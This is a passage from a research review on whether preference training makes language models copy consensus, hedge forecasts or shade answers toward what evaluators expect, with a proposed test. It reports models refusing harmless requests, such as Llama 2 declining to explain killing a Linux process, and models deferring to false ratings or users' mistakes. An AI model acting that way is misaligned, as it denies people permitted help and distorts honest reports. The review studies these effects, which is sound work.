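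The false ratings are a better test. When the rating was hidden, GPT-5 disagreed with the analyst on 13% of reports, so its own judgement could have matched a false rating at most 13% of the time. When it was shown false ratings, it matched them 34% of the time. By the same reasoning, false ratings influenced every model except Gemma-7B. The models were wrong to follow them, because Hu and Zhao had picked them arbitrarily and the rest of the report generally supported a different rating.

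The real ratings also had almost no predictive value. Hu and Zhao classed 30% of the stocks as bullish, 40% as neutral and 30% as bearish, based on their later returns. The analysts were right 33% of the time, while always answering "neutral" would have been right 40% of the time. Analysts had rated 72% of the stocks bullish, and ratings assigned at random in the same proportions would also have been right about 33% of the time. Any weight the models gave to these ratings was therefore too much, though this would have been almost impossible to detect from a single report.

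Copying the rating did little harm, because the models' own judgement was no better. Hu and Zhao measured accuracy and did not have the models trade. Almost every model was about 33% accurate when it saw the rating, which was slightly worse than GPT-5 without it and clearly better than some of the small models without it. When Hu and Zhao removed both the rating and other opinionated sentences from the reports, accuracy generally rose, but no model reached 40%.

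### Earnings forecasts

Analysts' earnings forecasts are much better evidence than these ratings, so staying close to them is often sensible. In *From SEC Filings to Financial Signals*, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models to forecast companies' next-quarter earnings per share. The models read part of each company's latest quarterly filing, along with financial data and a summary of analysts' forecasts.

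When the models gave a forecast directly, it fell on average at the 43rd percentile of the analysts' forecasts, a little below the middle. But only 41% of these forecasts lay between the lowest and highest analysts' forecasts, while 35% were below that range and 24% were above it.

In another version, the models gave only an adjustment to the analysts' average and had instructions to keep it near zero unless the filing contained strong evidence. The share of forecasts inside the analysts' range rose to 60%, but the average error against reported earnings also rose. The models beat the median analyst about as often as before, so a few very large misses may explain the increase in error.

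The models could see the consensus in both versions, so the comparison doesn't show how seeing it affects their forecasts. They moved closer to it at least partly because the prompt told them to. Moving closer is also hard to call an error for a typical company, because even the strongest models, when forecasting directly, beat the median analyst only 40% to 43% of the time.

Wang and colleagues did withhold the analysts' forecasts in a separate task, where models predicted which companies' shares would do best after a filing. Adding the forecasts to the filing made almost no difference to accuracy. The models may have ignored the forecasts, or followed them without becoming more accurate.

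### Market prices

Prediction markets allow a cleaner comparison, because a price is a probability that can be scored like any other forecast. ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, takes half its questions from these markets. Its standard prompts include the market price from ten days before the forecast is due, so a model could repeat that price as its forecast.

Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, a forum post, worked out what repeating the price would score. The benchmark's index is

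$$100\,(1-\sqrt{B})$$

where B is the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, adjusted for the difficulty of the questions. Higher scores are better. ForecastBench also runs its own baseline models on identical questions with and without the price, which shows how much they use it.

| Forecaster | Score on market questions |
|---|---|
| Always 50% | 50.0 |
| Baseline models, price hidden | 51.5 |
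| Baseline models, price shown | 68.1 |
| Repeating the price shown | 70.9 |
| Median of superforecasters (people with outstanding records) | 75.6 |
| Cassi, the best-known AI entry in this comparison | 76.6 |

The baseline models did far better when they could see the price, but they would have done better still by copying it exactly. They departed from the consensus too much or in the wrong places.

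Most other entries had the same problem. Of 527 forecasters with enough resolved questions, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none did reliably better once Dominus corrected for the number of comparisons. Cassi and the superforecasters came closest to doing so. The test is slightly harsh because it uses the market price on the day forecasts were due, ten days after the price given in the prompts. But 204 of the 273 leaderboard entries also scored no better than someone repeating the older price.

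Some models' forecasts are very close to the market's. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, pointed to one model whose forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it had seen. Dominus warns that this doesn't prove the model copied the market. Outside entrants don't publish their prompts, and two good forecasters will often agree.

A model can sometimes do better than repeating the market price, because its forecast may draw on information the price doesn't reflect. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that searches the news and combines several forecasts. The system did slightly worse than market prices on 1,610 questions, but combining its forecasts with the prices did better than the prices alone. *Forecasting Future Language* (2026) also reports gains from combining model forecasts with market prices, in markets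 on which words executives will say in earnings calls.

Results in *TimeSeek* (Lee, Mostafa and Shastri, 2026) suggest that a model should follow a market much more closely when the price is near 0% or 100% than when it is near 50%. Ten models forecast 150 markets at five stages without seeing the price. All ten did worse than the market overall, but seven did better when the price was between 40% and 60%, some only barely. When Claude Opus 4.5 differed from a price in that range by more than 20 points, it beat the market 81% of the time. When it differed by that much from a price below 10% or above 90%, it beat the market only 20% of the time. These figures are simple averages without margins of error.

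### Majorities and popularity

Models that neglected other people's trades may still follow a crowd when its opinion is easier to read. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) adapted an experiment in which people chose among unfamiliar songs. It used large populations of agents, each run on one of 13 models. The agents saw the titles of 48 newly generated songs, and each agent chose four, read the lyrics and decided which to recommend. Some agents could also see how many recommendations each song already had.

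Seeing the counts shifted every model's recommendations from those it made independently. The average shift was about nine times as large as among people in the original study, and four times as large when the songs were also listed in order of popularity. The comparison with people is rough, because they listened to real songs and downloaded them. Reasoning models shifted much less than the others, and GPT-5 was close to the human level when songs were listed by popularity.

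No song is the correct choice, so following the counts wasn't an error in the way that following a false rating was. It may even be a reasonable way to choose four songs from a list of titles. But the counts soon stopped being good evidence of quality, because later agents were largely copying choices that were themselves copied, much as Banerjee's diners do. When songs were listed by popularity, the choices of the first 30 agents predicted later success better than the songs' independent appeal did, for all 13 models.

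Models are more likely to follow others when they have little reason to prefer their own answer. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested six models with up to ten other participants who favoured a different word. With ten other participants, the models' choices shifted by 30 percentage points when the alternative was nearly as plausible as their own choice, and not at all when it was implausible. Rational learning from others' answers would produce a similar pattern, so the shift alone doesn't show that the models gave those answers too much weight.

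In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), models with at most 4 billion parameters followed a wrong majority about 28% of the time, compared with 7% for models with at least 27 billion. Adding one dissenting peer made the large models conform less, but small and medium-sized models mostly kept giving the wrong answer until the peers who gave it were nearly outnumbered. These models' answers seem to have depended more on how many peers agreed than on the evidence.

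A model that yields to a majority may still retain its original premise internally. *Silent Dissent* (2026) looked for traces of agents' original premises in their internal activity after they had yielded. The share of agents that yielded ranged from 8% for one small Qwen model to 90% for a Llama model. The trace remained strong in the Qwen model and nearly vanished in the Llama model. However, merely mentioning another premise weakened the trace in Llama about as much as yielding did, so the weaker trace doesn't show that the model had abandoned its original premise.

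### Whether preference training is the cause

None of the studies of trades, ratings, earnings or market prices compared a model before and after its developer's own preference training. They found copying in finished models, so its cause is unknown. Models could have learned to defer to experts during pretraining or supervised fine-tuning. The studies also don't show whether preference training caused the models' independence in the trading game.

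Hu and Zhao showed that further preference training can reduce copying in a finished model. They used DPO to train three open models to prefer answers that disregarded the analyst's opinion over answers that followed it, and reported that the models then herded less and rated stocks more accurately. But they knew how the stocks had performed when they wrote the preferred answers, and ordinary raters would not.

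*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) compared instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B with its base model, but it studied agreement with a single user, not a consensus. It identified attention heads, small components that move information between parts of a text, that lead the model to repeat a user's answer. Most of the strongest heads already had this effect after pretraining. Instruction tuning more than doubled the effect of the ten strongest heads in the earlier of two groups. The comparison treats everything after pretraining as a single step, so it can't separate the effect of preference judgements from that of supervised fine-tuning.

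## Whether models avoid extreme forecasts, risk and commitment

A model can also play safe without following anyone, by keeping its probabilities away from 0% and 100%, choosing the less risky option, or declining to commit to an answer. People have blamed all of these habits on RLHF, often without testing that explanation. But a model can look cautious only because it is poorly informed.

### Extreme forecasts

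Prophet Arena is a benchmark in which models forecast events traded on Kalshi, an American prediction market. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) compares models' probabilities with market prices on 100 of these events, using only outcomes that came true. The models usually gave these outcomes a lower probability than the market did, which Yang and colleagues call conservatism. Llama 4 Scout seldom gave a probability near 100%, even when the market price was almost that high, while GPT-5 and Grok 4 stayed closer to the market price.

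Looking only at events that happened makes any less informed forecaster look timid. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 possible events happen. The market gives half of the 1,000 a 90% chance and the rest 10%. A model with less information divides the events differently, giving half a 70% chance and the rest 30%. Both are well calibrated, meaning that events happen as often as forecast. Among the 500 events that happen, the market gave 90% to 450 and 10% to 50, an average of 82%. The model gave 70% to 350 and 30% to 150, an average of 58%. It looks 24 points too cautious, although its forecasts are right for the information it has. Among the events that didn't happen, the model's average is 42% and the market's is 18%, so the model looks alarmist.

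For any calibrated forecaster whose forecasts p have the average p̄,

$$\text{average forecast for events that happen}=\bar p+\frac{\operatorname{Var}(p)}{\bar p}$$

Better information spreads the forecasts out, which raises the variance and therefore this average.

Missing information can't be the whole explanation here, because the prompts included the market price. A model that used the price well would have at least as much information as the market. But a model that averaged a sound price of 90% with its own uninformed guess of 50% would forecast 70% for events that happen 90% of the time, which is too cautious given the information it had. The prices may instead have been too extreme, in which case the models were right to stay closer to 50%.

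Calibration data on all events, including those that didn't happen, would show whether the models' forecasts are too timid. If events given a 70% chance happen 90% of the time, the forecasts are timid, and if they happen half the time, the forecasts are overconfident. Across 1,367 events in Prophet Arena, the average gap between forecasts and actual frequencies was 4 to 7 percentage points for the five models that Yang and colleagues feature and 7 points for the market, so these models were at least as well calibrated as the market. But this measure ignores the direction of the gap, so it can't show whether the remaining errors were timid.

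Alur and colleagues give more direct evidence of timidity. They report that language models hedge toward 50% and say that RLHF is the likely cause, but they don't test this. To correct the forecasts of their own system, they multiplied the log-odds by √3:

$$\ln\frac{\hat p}{1-\hat p}=\sqrt{3}\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

This turns 60% into 67% and 85% into 95%. On ForecastBench questions, it improved the system's Brier score from 0.1140 to 0.1076.

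However, the system had averaged ten forecasts before this step, and averaging alone can make forecasts too timid. Suppose two forecasters start from even odds, and each has independent evidence that justifies 70%. Their combined evidence justifies 84%, but the average of their forecasts is still 70%. Alur and colleagues found that the combined predictions of human superforecasters also improved when moved away from 50%, which RLHF can't explain. The best multiplier for the human predictions was 1.72, almost exactly √3. The system's was 2.27, so its forecasts may have been somewhat more timid than the humans'.

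Alur and colleagues also quote a model that justified stopping at 95% because "unexpected things might happen, and we need to be safe". Such explanations don't reliably show what produced a forecast. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) removed articles from a forecasting model's prompt. In 23% of the cases where this had a large effect, the forecast changed but the written reasoning did not.

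Newer results mostly suggest that models are not generally timid. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) applied the same kind of outward correction to forecasts by GPT-5.1, which could search the news. On questions from May to July 2026, the correction made the Brier score 1.7% worse, while slightly shrinking the forecasts made it 0.9% better. The different result may be due as much to the use of single forecasts instead of averages as to the newer model.

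Other tests found clear overconfidence. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) tested five models on 300 Kalshi questions without market prices or news. When the models were more than 90% confident, they were wrong 15% to 32% of the time. Even the best calibrated model, Claude Opus 4.5, was too extreme in both directions. Events it gave about a 95% chance happened 70% of the time, and events it gave about a 5% chance happened 19% of the time. These two rates come from only 20 and 36 forecasts, but they count every outcome, so they avoid the problem of looking only at events that happened.

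Forecasts should stay near the middle when a model has little information about an event. That was the case in Li, Li and Cong (2026), *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, where four Claude models also saw only the questions, this time from the prediction market Polymarket. Their Brier scores ranged from 0.183 to 0.192, compared with about 0.216 for giving every event a probability equal to the share of events that happened. Li and colleagues describe the models as converging on "hedged" predictions.

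The direction of the error can also change with the subject. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) reports that a model tended to be overconfident on Polymarket questions and underconfident on questions from DBnomics, a database of economic statistics. General caution learned from raters would not easily explain both results.

None of these studies compares forecasts before and after preference training. The closest evidence is from Leng and colleagues, who found that models state higher confidence after such training, the opposite of what Alur and colleagues suggest. Overconfidence also doesn't require raters. Sarfati and colleagues' main model, Eternis-Forecaster 8B, was overconfident even though it learned to forecast from rewards based on actual outcomes. It may have inherited some of that overconfidence from Qwen3-8B, the model it was built from.

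### Risk

People's attitudes to risk affect what they do with a forecast. Two advisers can agree that a project has a 60% chance of success and still disagree about whether to invest. A cautious choice by a model is therefore no evidence that it has distorted its forecast.

In *How Ethical Should AI Be?*, Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2024) provide the best-known evidence that alignment makes models cautious. They started with a version of Mistral 7B, a small open model, that the company OpenPipe had already optimised. They used a public set of about 180 questions, roughly 60 each on harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty. Each question had a good answer and a bad one. When a user asks how to make a bomb, for instance, the good answer is a refusal. Using three quarters of the questions, they trained one model on each principle and a fourth on all three.

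The table compares the starting model with the one trained on all three principles.

| Measure | Starting model | Trained on all three |
|---|---|---|
| Described itself as risk-averse | A minority of answers | 98% of answers |
| Amount of $10 staked on a bet | $6.98 | $1.82 |
| Share put in an American stock fund, given returns from normal times | 54% | 35% |
| Share put in the same fund, given returns from recessions | 43% | 4% |
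| Mean investment score | 0.124 | 0.001 |

These are large changes for about 135 training examples, and they persisted when the model was prompted to love risk. Ouyang and colleagues describe fine-tuning with OpenPipe's default settings and loss function. They mention neither a reward model nor a comparative method such as DPO, although their pairs of answers would have suited a comparative method. No rater judged answers that the model had written. The experiment therefore shows that a model can become risk-averse by learning from a small amount of content, some of it cautious, but it doesn't test comparative feedback. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that a hidden safety bias in a reward function might be responsible, but the procedure they describe doesn't include one.

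It is also unclear which part of the content mattered. The model trained only on harmlessness always described itself as risk-neutral and staked exactly $5, and the one trained only on helpfulness behaved almost the same way. Ouyang and colleagues saw strong caution when they combined all three sets, which also tripled the number of examples.

The bet was equally likely to double the stake or lose it, so its expected gain was zero. Anyone even slightly averse to risk should have staked nothing, so it is hard to call a $1.82 stake underinvestment.

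For the investment score, the models read parts of transcripts in which managers of large American companies discussed their results, then judged how each company planned to change its capital spending. A substantial increase scored 1 and a substantial decrease scored −1. "No change" and "no information is provided" both scored 0, so the fall to 0.001 could mean that the model predicted little change, or that it had largely stopped making definite predictions. Its scores no longer predicted companies' actual spending with statistical significance. The model trained only on harmlessness also scored much lower than the starting model, at 0.050, yet predicted spending better, so some of the starting model's higher score was probably unjustified optimism.

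This is an early result from one small model, and later work didn't find the same caution in other models. *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs* (2025) found a strong tendency to take risks in both models it tested, which were from the Llama and OLMo families.

Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, tested six models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, alongside 100 people. Each participant flew a simulated drone through wind, decided how urgently patients needed treatment, divided money among investments, and rated the danger in each situation. Sun and colleagues could then compare how boldly participants acted when they saw the same amount of danger, and so distinguish a preference for safety from a misjudgment of the risk.

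The models clustered near the human average, not at the cautious end. Five of the six ranked in the same order from boldest to most cautious in all three tasks. The sixth, Grok 4, was the boldest in the drone task and the most cautious in the tasks involving patients and money.

Sun and colleagues argue that alignment averages over many people's feedback and so pushes models toward a middling attitude. But they tested only finished models, and they acknowledge that behaviour alone can't show whether the differences between models come from pretraining data, architecture or reward models. Six models would probably also cover a narrower range than 100 people, whatever their training.

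### Refusals and noncommittal answers

A model has a reason to refuse harmless requests when developers penalise harmful answers much more than useless ones. The same arithmetic applies to grading that penalises wrong answers. If a useful answer scores 1, a refusal 0 and a harmful answer −99, refusing has the higher expected score whenever the chance of harm is above 1%.

Suppose 1,000 users ask how to kill something, and 20 of them intend harm. A model that can't distinguish the requests estimates a 2% risk for each, so it refuses them all, including 980 harmless ones. A model that correctly interprets "kill a Linux process" as stopping a running program would estimate a risk near zero for that request and answer it. Unnecessary refusals can therefore become rarer because developers reduce the penalty or because models interpret requests more accurately.

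The calculation also assumes that a refusal does no harm and so scores 0. *The Pitfalls of Over-Alignment* (2025), a position paper, argues that overly cautious answers about health are themselves dangerous. If a refusal scored −4 instead, the model should answer whenever the chance of harm was below 5%.

Training can penalize risky answers in several ways. Raters may personally prefer refusals, or they may be applying the developers' written policy. Developers may also add safety examples in which the right response is to decline. Only raters who follow their own preferences resemble the economists' evaluators, whose own beliefs distort what they reward. Ouyang and colleagues' experiment suggests that safety examples can have a strong effect even without raters.

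The Linux request is a real example from Llama 2 Chat, which Meta released in 2023. The model refused to explain how to kill a process and objected to harming "any other living being". In *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation*, Lambert says that people usually blame RLHF for such refusals, but attributes them mainly to an overly cautious period of development, when safety was one of the things developers could really steer with RLHF. Lambert adds that the story faded quickly. On this account, the refusals came mostly from what developers chose to reward. However, this is an informed practitioner's judgement, and it doesn't separate the effects of raters, policies and data.

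*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives more recent figures on refusals, although they were not its main subject. It gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and counted any reply without a usable answer as a refusal. Most refusals came on questions that asked for a particular word from a well-known text, such as the fifth word of a chapter in a Harry Potter book. OpenAI's models and Google's Gemini 2.5 models accounted for most of them, usually citing copyright. Anthropic's models and the newer Gemini 3 models almost never refused.

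Refusing to supply one word seems unnecessary, and a copyright policy is a more likely cause than raters' preferences. These results show that the tendency to refuse harmless requests differs greatly between developers and between generations of models. They cover a narrow set of questions, so they don't show how often current models refuse such requests in ordinary use.

A model can avoid a penalty without refusing by giving a noncommittal answer. The evidence that preference training encourages such answers is somewhat stronger, since reward models favoured vague answers more than people did. Lambert also lists hedging and uninformative replies among the traits of early chat models that developers had over-optimised, meaning that further training raised reward scores while real quality fell.

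Refusing and avoiding risk may be related. Ouyang and colleagues asked each of 30 finished models about its attitude to risk 180 times. Models that refused to answer more often staked less in the $10 bet, about $1.20 less for every 100 additional refusals. The correlation doesn't show that the same training caused both.

### Conventional content and confident tone

These results don't fit a general tendency to play it safe, because models that refuse or answer vaguely can also be overconfident. One proposal is that training makes models give conventional answers in a confident tone. Raters who can't check answers could reward both traits.

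In the growth example, when the evidence justifies a forecast of 3%, there is an 80% chance that growth will be between about 2.1% and 3.9%. A model that fits the proposal might forecast growth of 2.5% and describe a range of 2.3% to 2.7% as almost certain. That forecast is too close to the common prior of 2%, and the range is much too narrow, because the real chance that growth will fall within it is about 17%.

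A probability for a yes-or-no event doesn't cleanly separate the forecast from the confidence in it, because a figure like 95% expresses both. Claude Opus 4.5's forecasts of about 95% for events that happened 70% of the time are overconfident, but they aren't obviously conventional. A researcher would have to compare them with what other people expected to determine whether they were conventional.

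The claim about tone is better supported. Reward models penalise expressions of doubt, and stated confidence rises after preference training. But not every finished model sounds too sure. In ConfidenceBench, ffrench-Constant and colleagues measured overconfidence by subtracting each model's accuracy from its average stated confidence. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four kinds of question, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was severely overconfident on questions about physical situations and words in texts. Even Gemini was slightly underconfident on questions it had no way of answering, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Models tended to state 25% confidence on those questions, the chance of guessing correctly among four options, but they were right more often than that.

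A model's stated confidence can also differ from its internal information. Sarfati and colleagues trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to estimate whether its forecast was correct. The probes were much better calibrated than the model's stated confidence. A model can therefore sound surer than its internal information warrants, so training could plausibly change tone without changing content.

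The claim about content has weaker support. Models adopted false analyst ratings and agreed with users' mistakes, but agreeing with a user's mistake may mean departing from what most people believe, and models in the trading game ignored other traders. A direct test of the proposal would require measuring content and tone in the same answers while knowing what the model's evidence warranted, and none of the studies described here did this.

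## How to test a model for these effects and reduce them

To measure content and tone separately, a researcher has to know what the model's evidence warrants. A researcher who invents the problems can know this, because they decide what evidence each problem contains. The test proposed here builds on the economists' regressions and on the AI experiments that varied what a model could see or believed about its evaluator.

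### A test with a known right answer

In one possible problem, growth in the invented country of Norland averages 2%, with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. A private survey, whose errors also have a standard deviation of 1 point, indicates growth of 4% next year. The honest forecast is 3%, as in the growth example. Using an invented country prevents the model from adding anything it learned in training about a real one.

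1. Write several hundred such problems with different averages, survey results and survey reliabilities. Ask for a forecast and for a range that has an 80% chance of containing the outcome.
2. Give the problems to versions of the same model saved before and after preference training. Tulu 3 and Olmo 3 are available in such versions.
3. Vary what the model is told about its evaluation. In one condition, readers who know only Norland's past growth will rate the forecast immediately. In another, a program will score its squared error once the growth figure comes out.
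4. Vary whether the model sees other forecasts, and how much evidence is behind them.
5. Present each problem again as a plain statistics exercise, to check that the model can work out the answer.

If forecasts differ between the saved versions, training has changed the model's habits. If they differ between the two kinds of evaluation, the model is responding to its evaluator. A model could have the habit without responding to the evaluator. Mentioning evaluation in the prompt may reveal to the model that it is being tested. Training copies of the model on invented documents, as Højmark and colleagues did, would reduce that risk but take more work.

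Comparing saved versions of a model can't show which feature of the preference data caused a change. A cleaner experiment would train two copies of a model on the same pairs of answers. The raters for one copy would know only Norland's past growth, while the raters for the other would also know the honest forecast. Any consistent difference in shading would come from what the raters knew.

In step 4, the other forecasts should be far from the prior. Suppose five banks forecast 6%, but have seen only the past figures and the same survey as the model. Their forecasts add no evidence, so the honest answer is still 3%. Shading would pull the model's answer below 3%, and copying would pull it above. If the 6% instead comes from a second, independent and equally reliable survey, the honest answer rises to 4%. A model that answers 3% in both cases is neglecting evidence, as the models in the trading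 game did. Replacing the banks with a user who expects 6% for no stated reason would test whether the model shifts its answer to agree with the user.

### Reading the results

Let F be the model's forecast, F* the honest forecast and μ the prior mean. The regression is

$$F-\mu=a+k\,(F^{*}-\mu)+\text{error}$$

The slope k is the share of the justified movement that the model makes. It is 1 for honest forecasts, less than 1 for shading and more than 1 for exaggeration. The table gives invented results for four problems, all with a prior mean of 2%.

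| Survey result | Honest forecast | Before preference training | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0% | 1.1% | 1.4% |
| 1% | 1.5% | 1.4% | 1.7% |
| 3% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.2% |
| 4% | 3.0% | 3.0% | 2.7% |

We calculate k here by multiplying each forecast's distance from 2 by the honest forecast's distance from 2, adding the products, and dividing by the sum of the squared honest distances. k fell from 0.98 before training to 0.62 (1.55/2.5) after it, so the trained model moves about three fifths as far from 2 as its evidence justifies.

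This regression avoids the problem with random errors that Clements found in tests on economic forecasters, because the forecast is on the left of the equation, where random errors make k less precise but don't bias it. In the earlier example where random errors of 0.35 points made shaded forecasts look honest, k would still be 0.5, with a margin of error of about ±0.1 for 100 problems.

A low k can have causes other than shading. A model that reveals only whether its evidence is above or below the prior mean would have a k of 0.64, but a plot of its forecasts would show two clusters instead of a line. A model may also have a low k because it weighs evidence badly. The next table shows k for three kinds of model as the survey's precision changes.

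| Survey precision | Honest model | Model that shades as Ottaviani and Sørensen predict | Model that always goes halfway to the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 2.50 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.63 |

The model in the last column ignores reliability. It would pass a test using only surveys with a precision of 1, but would appear to shade in a test using only the most precise surveys.

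Convergence needs a separate measure. Suppose several copies of a model each receive a different survey about the same country. Even if they forecast honestly, their errors will have a correlation of 0.5 because they share the prior. If each forecast contains a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the correlation falls to 0.33. Training that removed those random errors would return the correlation to 0.5 while k stayed at 1, whereas shading would raise it to 0.9.

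| Explanation | What the test would show |
|---|---|
| Shading | k below 1 with no other forecasts visible, although the model solves the exercise version |
| Copying | Movement toward the banks' 6% even when the banks have no further evidence |
| Convergence without shading | Errors more alike after training, with k still near 1 |
| Ignorance | The same mistakes in the exercise version, whoever the evaluator is |

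The width of the ranges measures tone. In the original problem, an honest 80% range is about 1.8 points wide, wherever the model centres it. A model that gave a k of 0.6 and ranges half a point wide would be conventional in content and overconfident in tone.

### Testing forecasts of real events

A model may behave differently on real events than on invented problems, so the test should include both. Prediction markets cover many real events, and the market price can serve as the consensus. But most of these events have yes-or-no outcomes, so the S-statistic, which counts how often forecasts overshoot or undershoot the outcome, doesn't work on them.

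The outcome of such an event is either 0 or 1, so any forecast between the two is too high if the event doesn't happen and too low if it does. Suppose the price is always 50% and an honest model forecasts 70% for some events and 30% for others. Its forecasts above the price overshoot 30% of the time, and those below undershoot 30% of the time, so S is 0.3, which would wrongly indicate herding.

The test can also wrongly indicate exaggeration. If the model honestly forecasts 30% when the price is 20%, and 70% when the price is 80%, S is 0.7. The test assumes that an honest forecast is equally likely to be too high or too low, but a 70% forecast should be too low 70% of the time, because the event should happen that often.

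Zitzewitz's regression still works because it uses averages. Events with an honest forecast of 70% happen 70% of the time, so if the price is 50%, the forecasts and the average outcome are both 20 points above it, and the slope is 1. If the model had reported 60% for the same events, the slope would be 2.

Unlike the regression for invented problems, this one has the forecast on the right of the equation, so random errors in the forecast can distort the result. Averaging repeated answers to each question would reduce those errors, but not errors that recur in every answer. The regression also needs a lot of data. If forecasts typically differ from the price by 10 points, the coefficient's margin of error is about ±0.3 even with 1,000 unrelated questions.

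### Rewarding accuracy

Developers can remove a model's incentive to shade its answers by rewarding accuracy under a rule fixed in advance. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's analysis, clients might promise to judge forecasters only by the size of their errors, but they would still want to know whose evidence was best. A developer can commit to the rule by writing it into the training program.

For probabilities, a common rule is the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome. If the evidence warrants a probability q and the model reports p, the expected penalty is

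$$q(1-q)+(p-q)^2$$

The model can change only the second term, which is smallest when p equals q. If q is 70%, the average penalty is 0.21 for reporting 70%, 0.25 for reporting 50% and 0.30 for reporting 100%. A reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one doesn't favor setting p equal to q. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) notes that such a reward trains for accuracy alone and should make a model overconfident.

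In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model to forecast questions from the prediction market Polymarket. The model read news headlines about each question and gave a probability. Its reward was based on the Brier score, which compares the probability with what happened. The researchers then tested the model on 1,265 later questions.

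| Forecaster | Brier score | Average calibration gap |
|---|---|---|
| Model before this training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| Trained model, seven answers combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket price | 0.151 | 0.043 |

Lower is better in both columns. The trained model beat o1, a leading model at the time, but not the market. Its score benefits from combining seven answers and from training on 100,000 extra questions that a program generated. Without either, the best version scored 0.199.

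A good scoring rule can still fail if the training algorithm distorts it. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, samples several answers to a question and subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. The standard version then divides the difference by the spread of rewards in the group. When Turtel and colleagues used this version without safeguards, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0% or 100%. Without the division, 7.9% were that extreme, although the model sometimes produced gibberish.

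Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, explain how the division changes the forecast that earns the highest reward. Suppose a model's answers are all close to 70%, which is what the evidence warrants. Small differences between the answers affect their Brier scores about 2.3 times as much when the event doesn't happen as when it does. Dividing by the spread removes this difference, so the model learns too little from the cases that surprise it. For closely grouped forecasts of a yes-or-no event, their result implies a new target of

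$$\frac{qp}{qp+(1-q)(1-p)}$$

With p and q both at 70%, the target is 84%. Once the model reaches 84%, the target rises to 93% and keeps rising toward 100%. With more than two possible outcomes, the division can also make forecasts too cautious. Subtracting the group's average causes no such distortion.

Ye and colleagues left out the division when they trained GLM-4.5-Air, a larger open model, to search for news and forecast the same events on several dates. Its Brier score fell from 0.731 to 0.626 on one benchmark and from 0.612 to 0.528 on another. (Many of these questions have more than two possible outcomes, so the scores aren't comparable with Turtel and colleagues'.) The division made the probabilities worse but hardly changed how often the outcome the model rated most likely was right, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

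They also distinguish failing to find evidence from reporting a probability that the evidence doesn't warrant. Shading is the second kind of error. They swapped which model gathered the evidence and which one read it, and found that training had improved both skills. But the reporting error can shrink whether the original forecasts were too conventional or too extreme, and none of these studies tested for shading.

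The main drawbacks of training on outcomes are delay and noise. Developers can train on past events if they keep later news out of the prompt, or they can wait for new events. *FutureWorld* (2026) used new events and reported better forecasts over eight consecutive days of training. A single outcome can also favour a worse forecast. If an event with a 70% chance doesn't happen, a forecast of 70% gets a squared-error penalty of 0.49, while a forecast of 30% gets only 0.09. Xu et al. (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, warn that rewarding a model on one outcome can lead it to rationalise what happened. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that prolonged training can push forecasts toward 0% and 100%, and suggests stopping early.

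### Why wins are a poor substitute for scores

It might seem equivalent to rank forecasters by how often they come closest to the truth. But this creates a contest, which rewards exaggeration.

Suppose ten models all estimate that an event has a 70% chance, and all report 70%. They tie, so each gets a tenth of the prize. If one reports 75% instead, it wins outright whenever the event happens, which is 70% of the time. Its expected Brier penalty rises only from 0.21 to 0.2125. The other models can then gain by reporting more than 75%. Rewarding the average Brier score instead of the number of wins removes this incentive.

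Competition may already have this effect on economists. Marinovic and colleagues fitted a model with both reputation and contest motives to forecasts of US economic growth that *Business Week* published from 1972 to 2004. The forecasters gave their own evidence a weight of about 0.27, twice the honest weight of 0.13. The estimated role of reputation was close to zero. Marinovic and colleagues acknowledge that overconfidence could also explain this, and that differences in forecasters' prior beliefs could inflate the estimate.

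In their theory, the two motives can produce honest forecasts, but only if they exactly cancel out. A developer would find it hard to maintain that balance.

### Why accuracy rewards may not reduce convergence

Models that learn from the same outcomes should move toward the same best forecasts. In the Norland test, removing random errors from honest forecasts is enough to raise the correlation between the copies' errors. Developers who want different models to make different mistakes therefore need more than an accuracy reward.

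Jajal, Mucha and colleagues (2026) provide a partial example in *Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on past company takeovers, using probabilities that blended the actual outcome with the market's estimate. On 404 later deals, the model's Brier score, weighted so that good and bad outcomes counted equally, improved from 0.201 to 0.151. The correlation between its forecasts and the market's rose from 0.30 to 0.36.

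The rise is small and isn't necessarily a fault, since a better forecaster should often agree more with a reasonably informed market. The market's estimate also made up as much as 30% of the training target, so the model may have learned to imitate it. The method was supervised fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning. The result therefore shows only that a model can become more accurate and closer to the consensus at the same time.

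### Expert raters and delayed ratings

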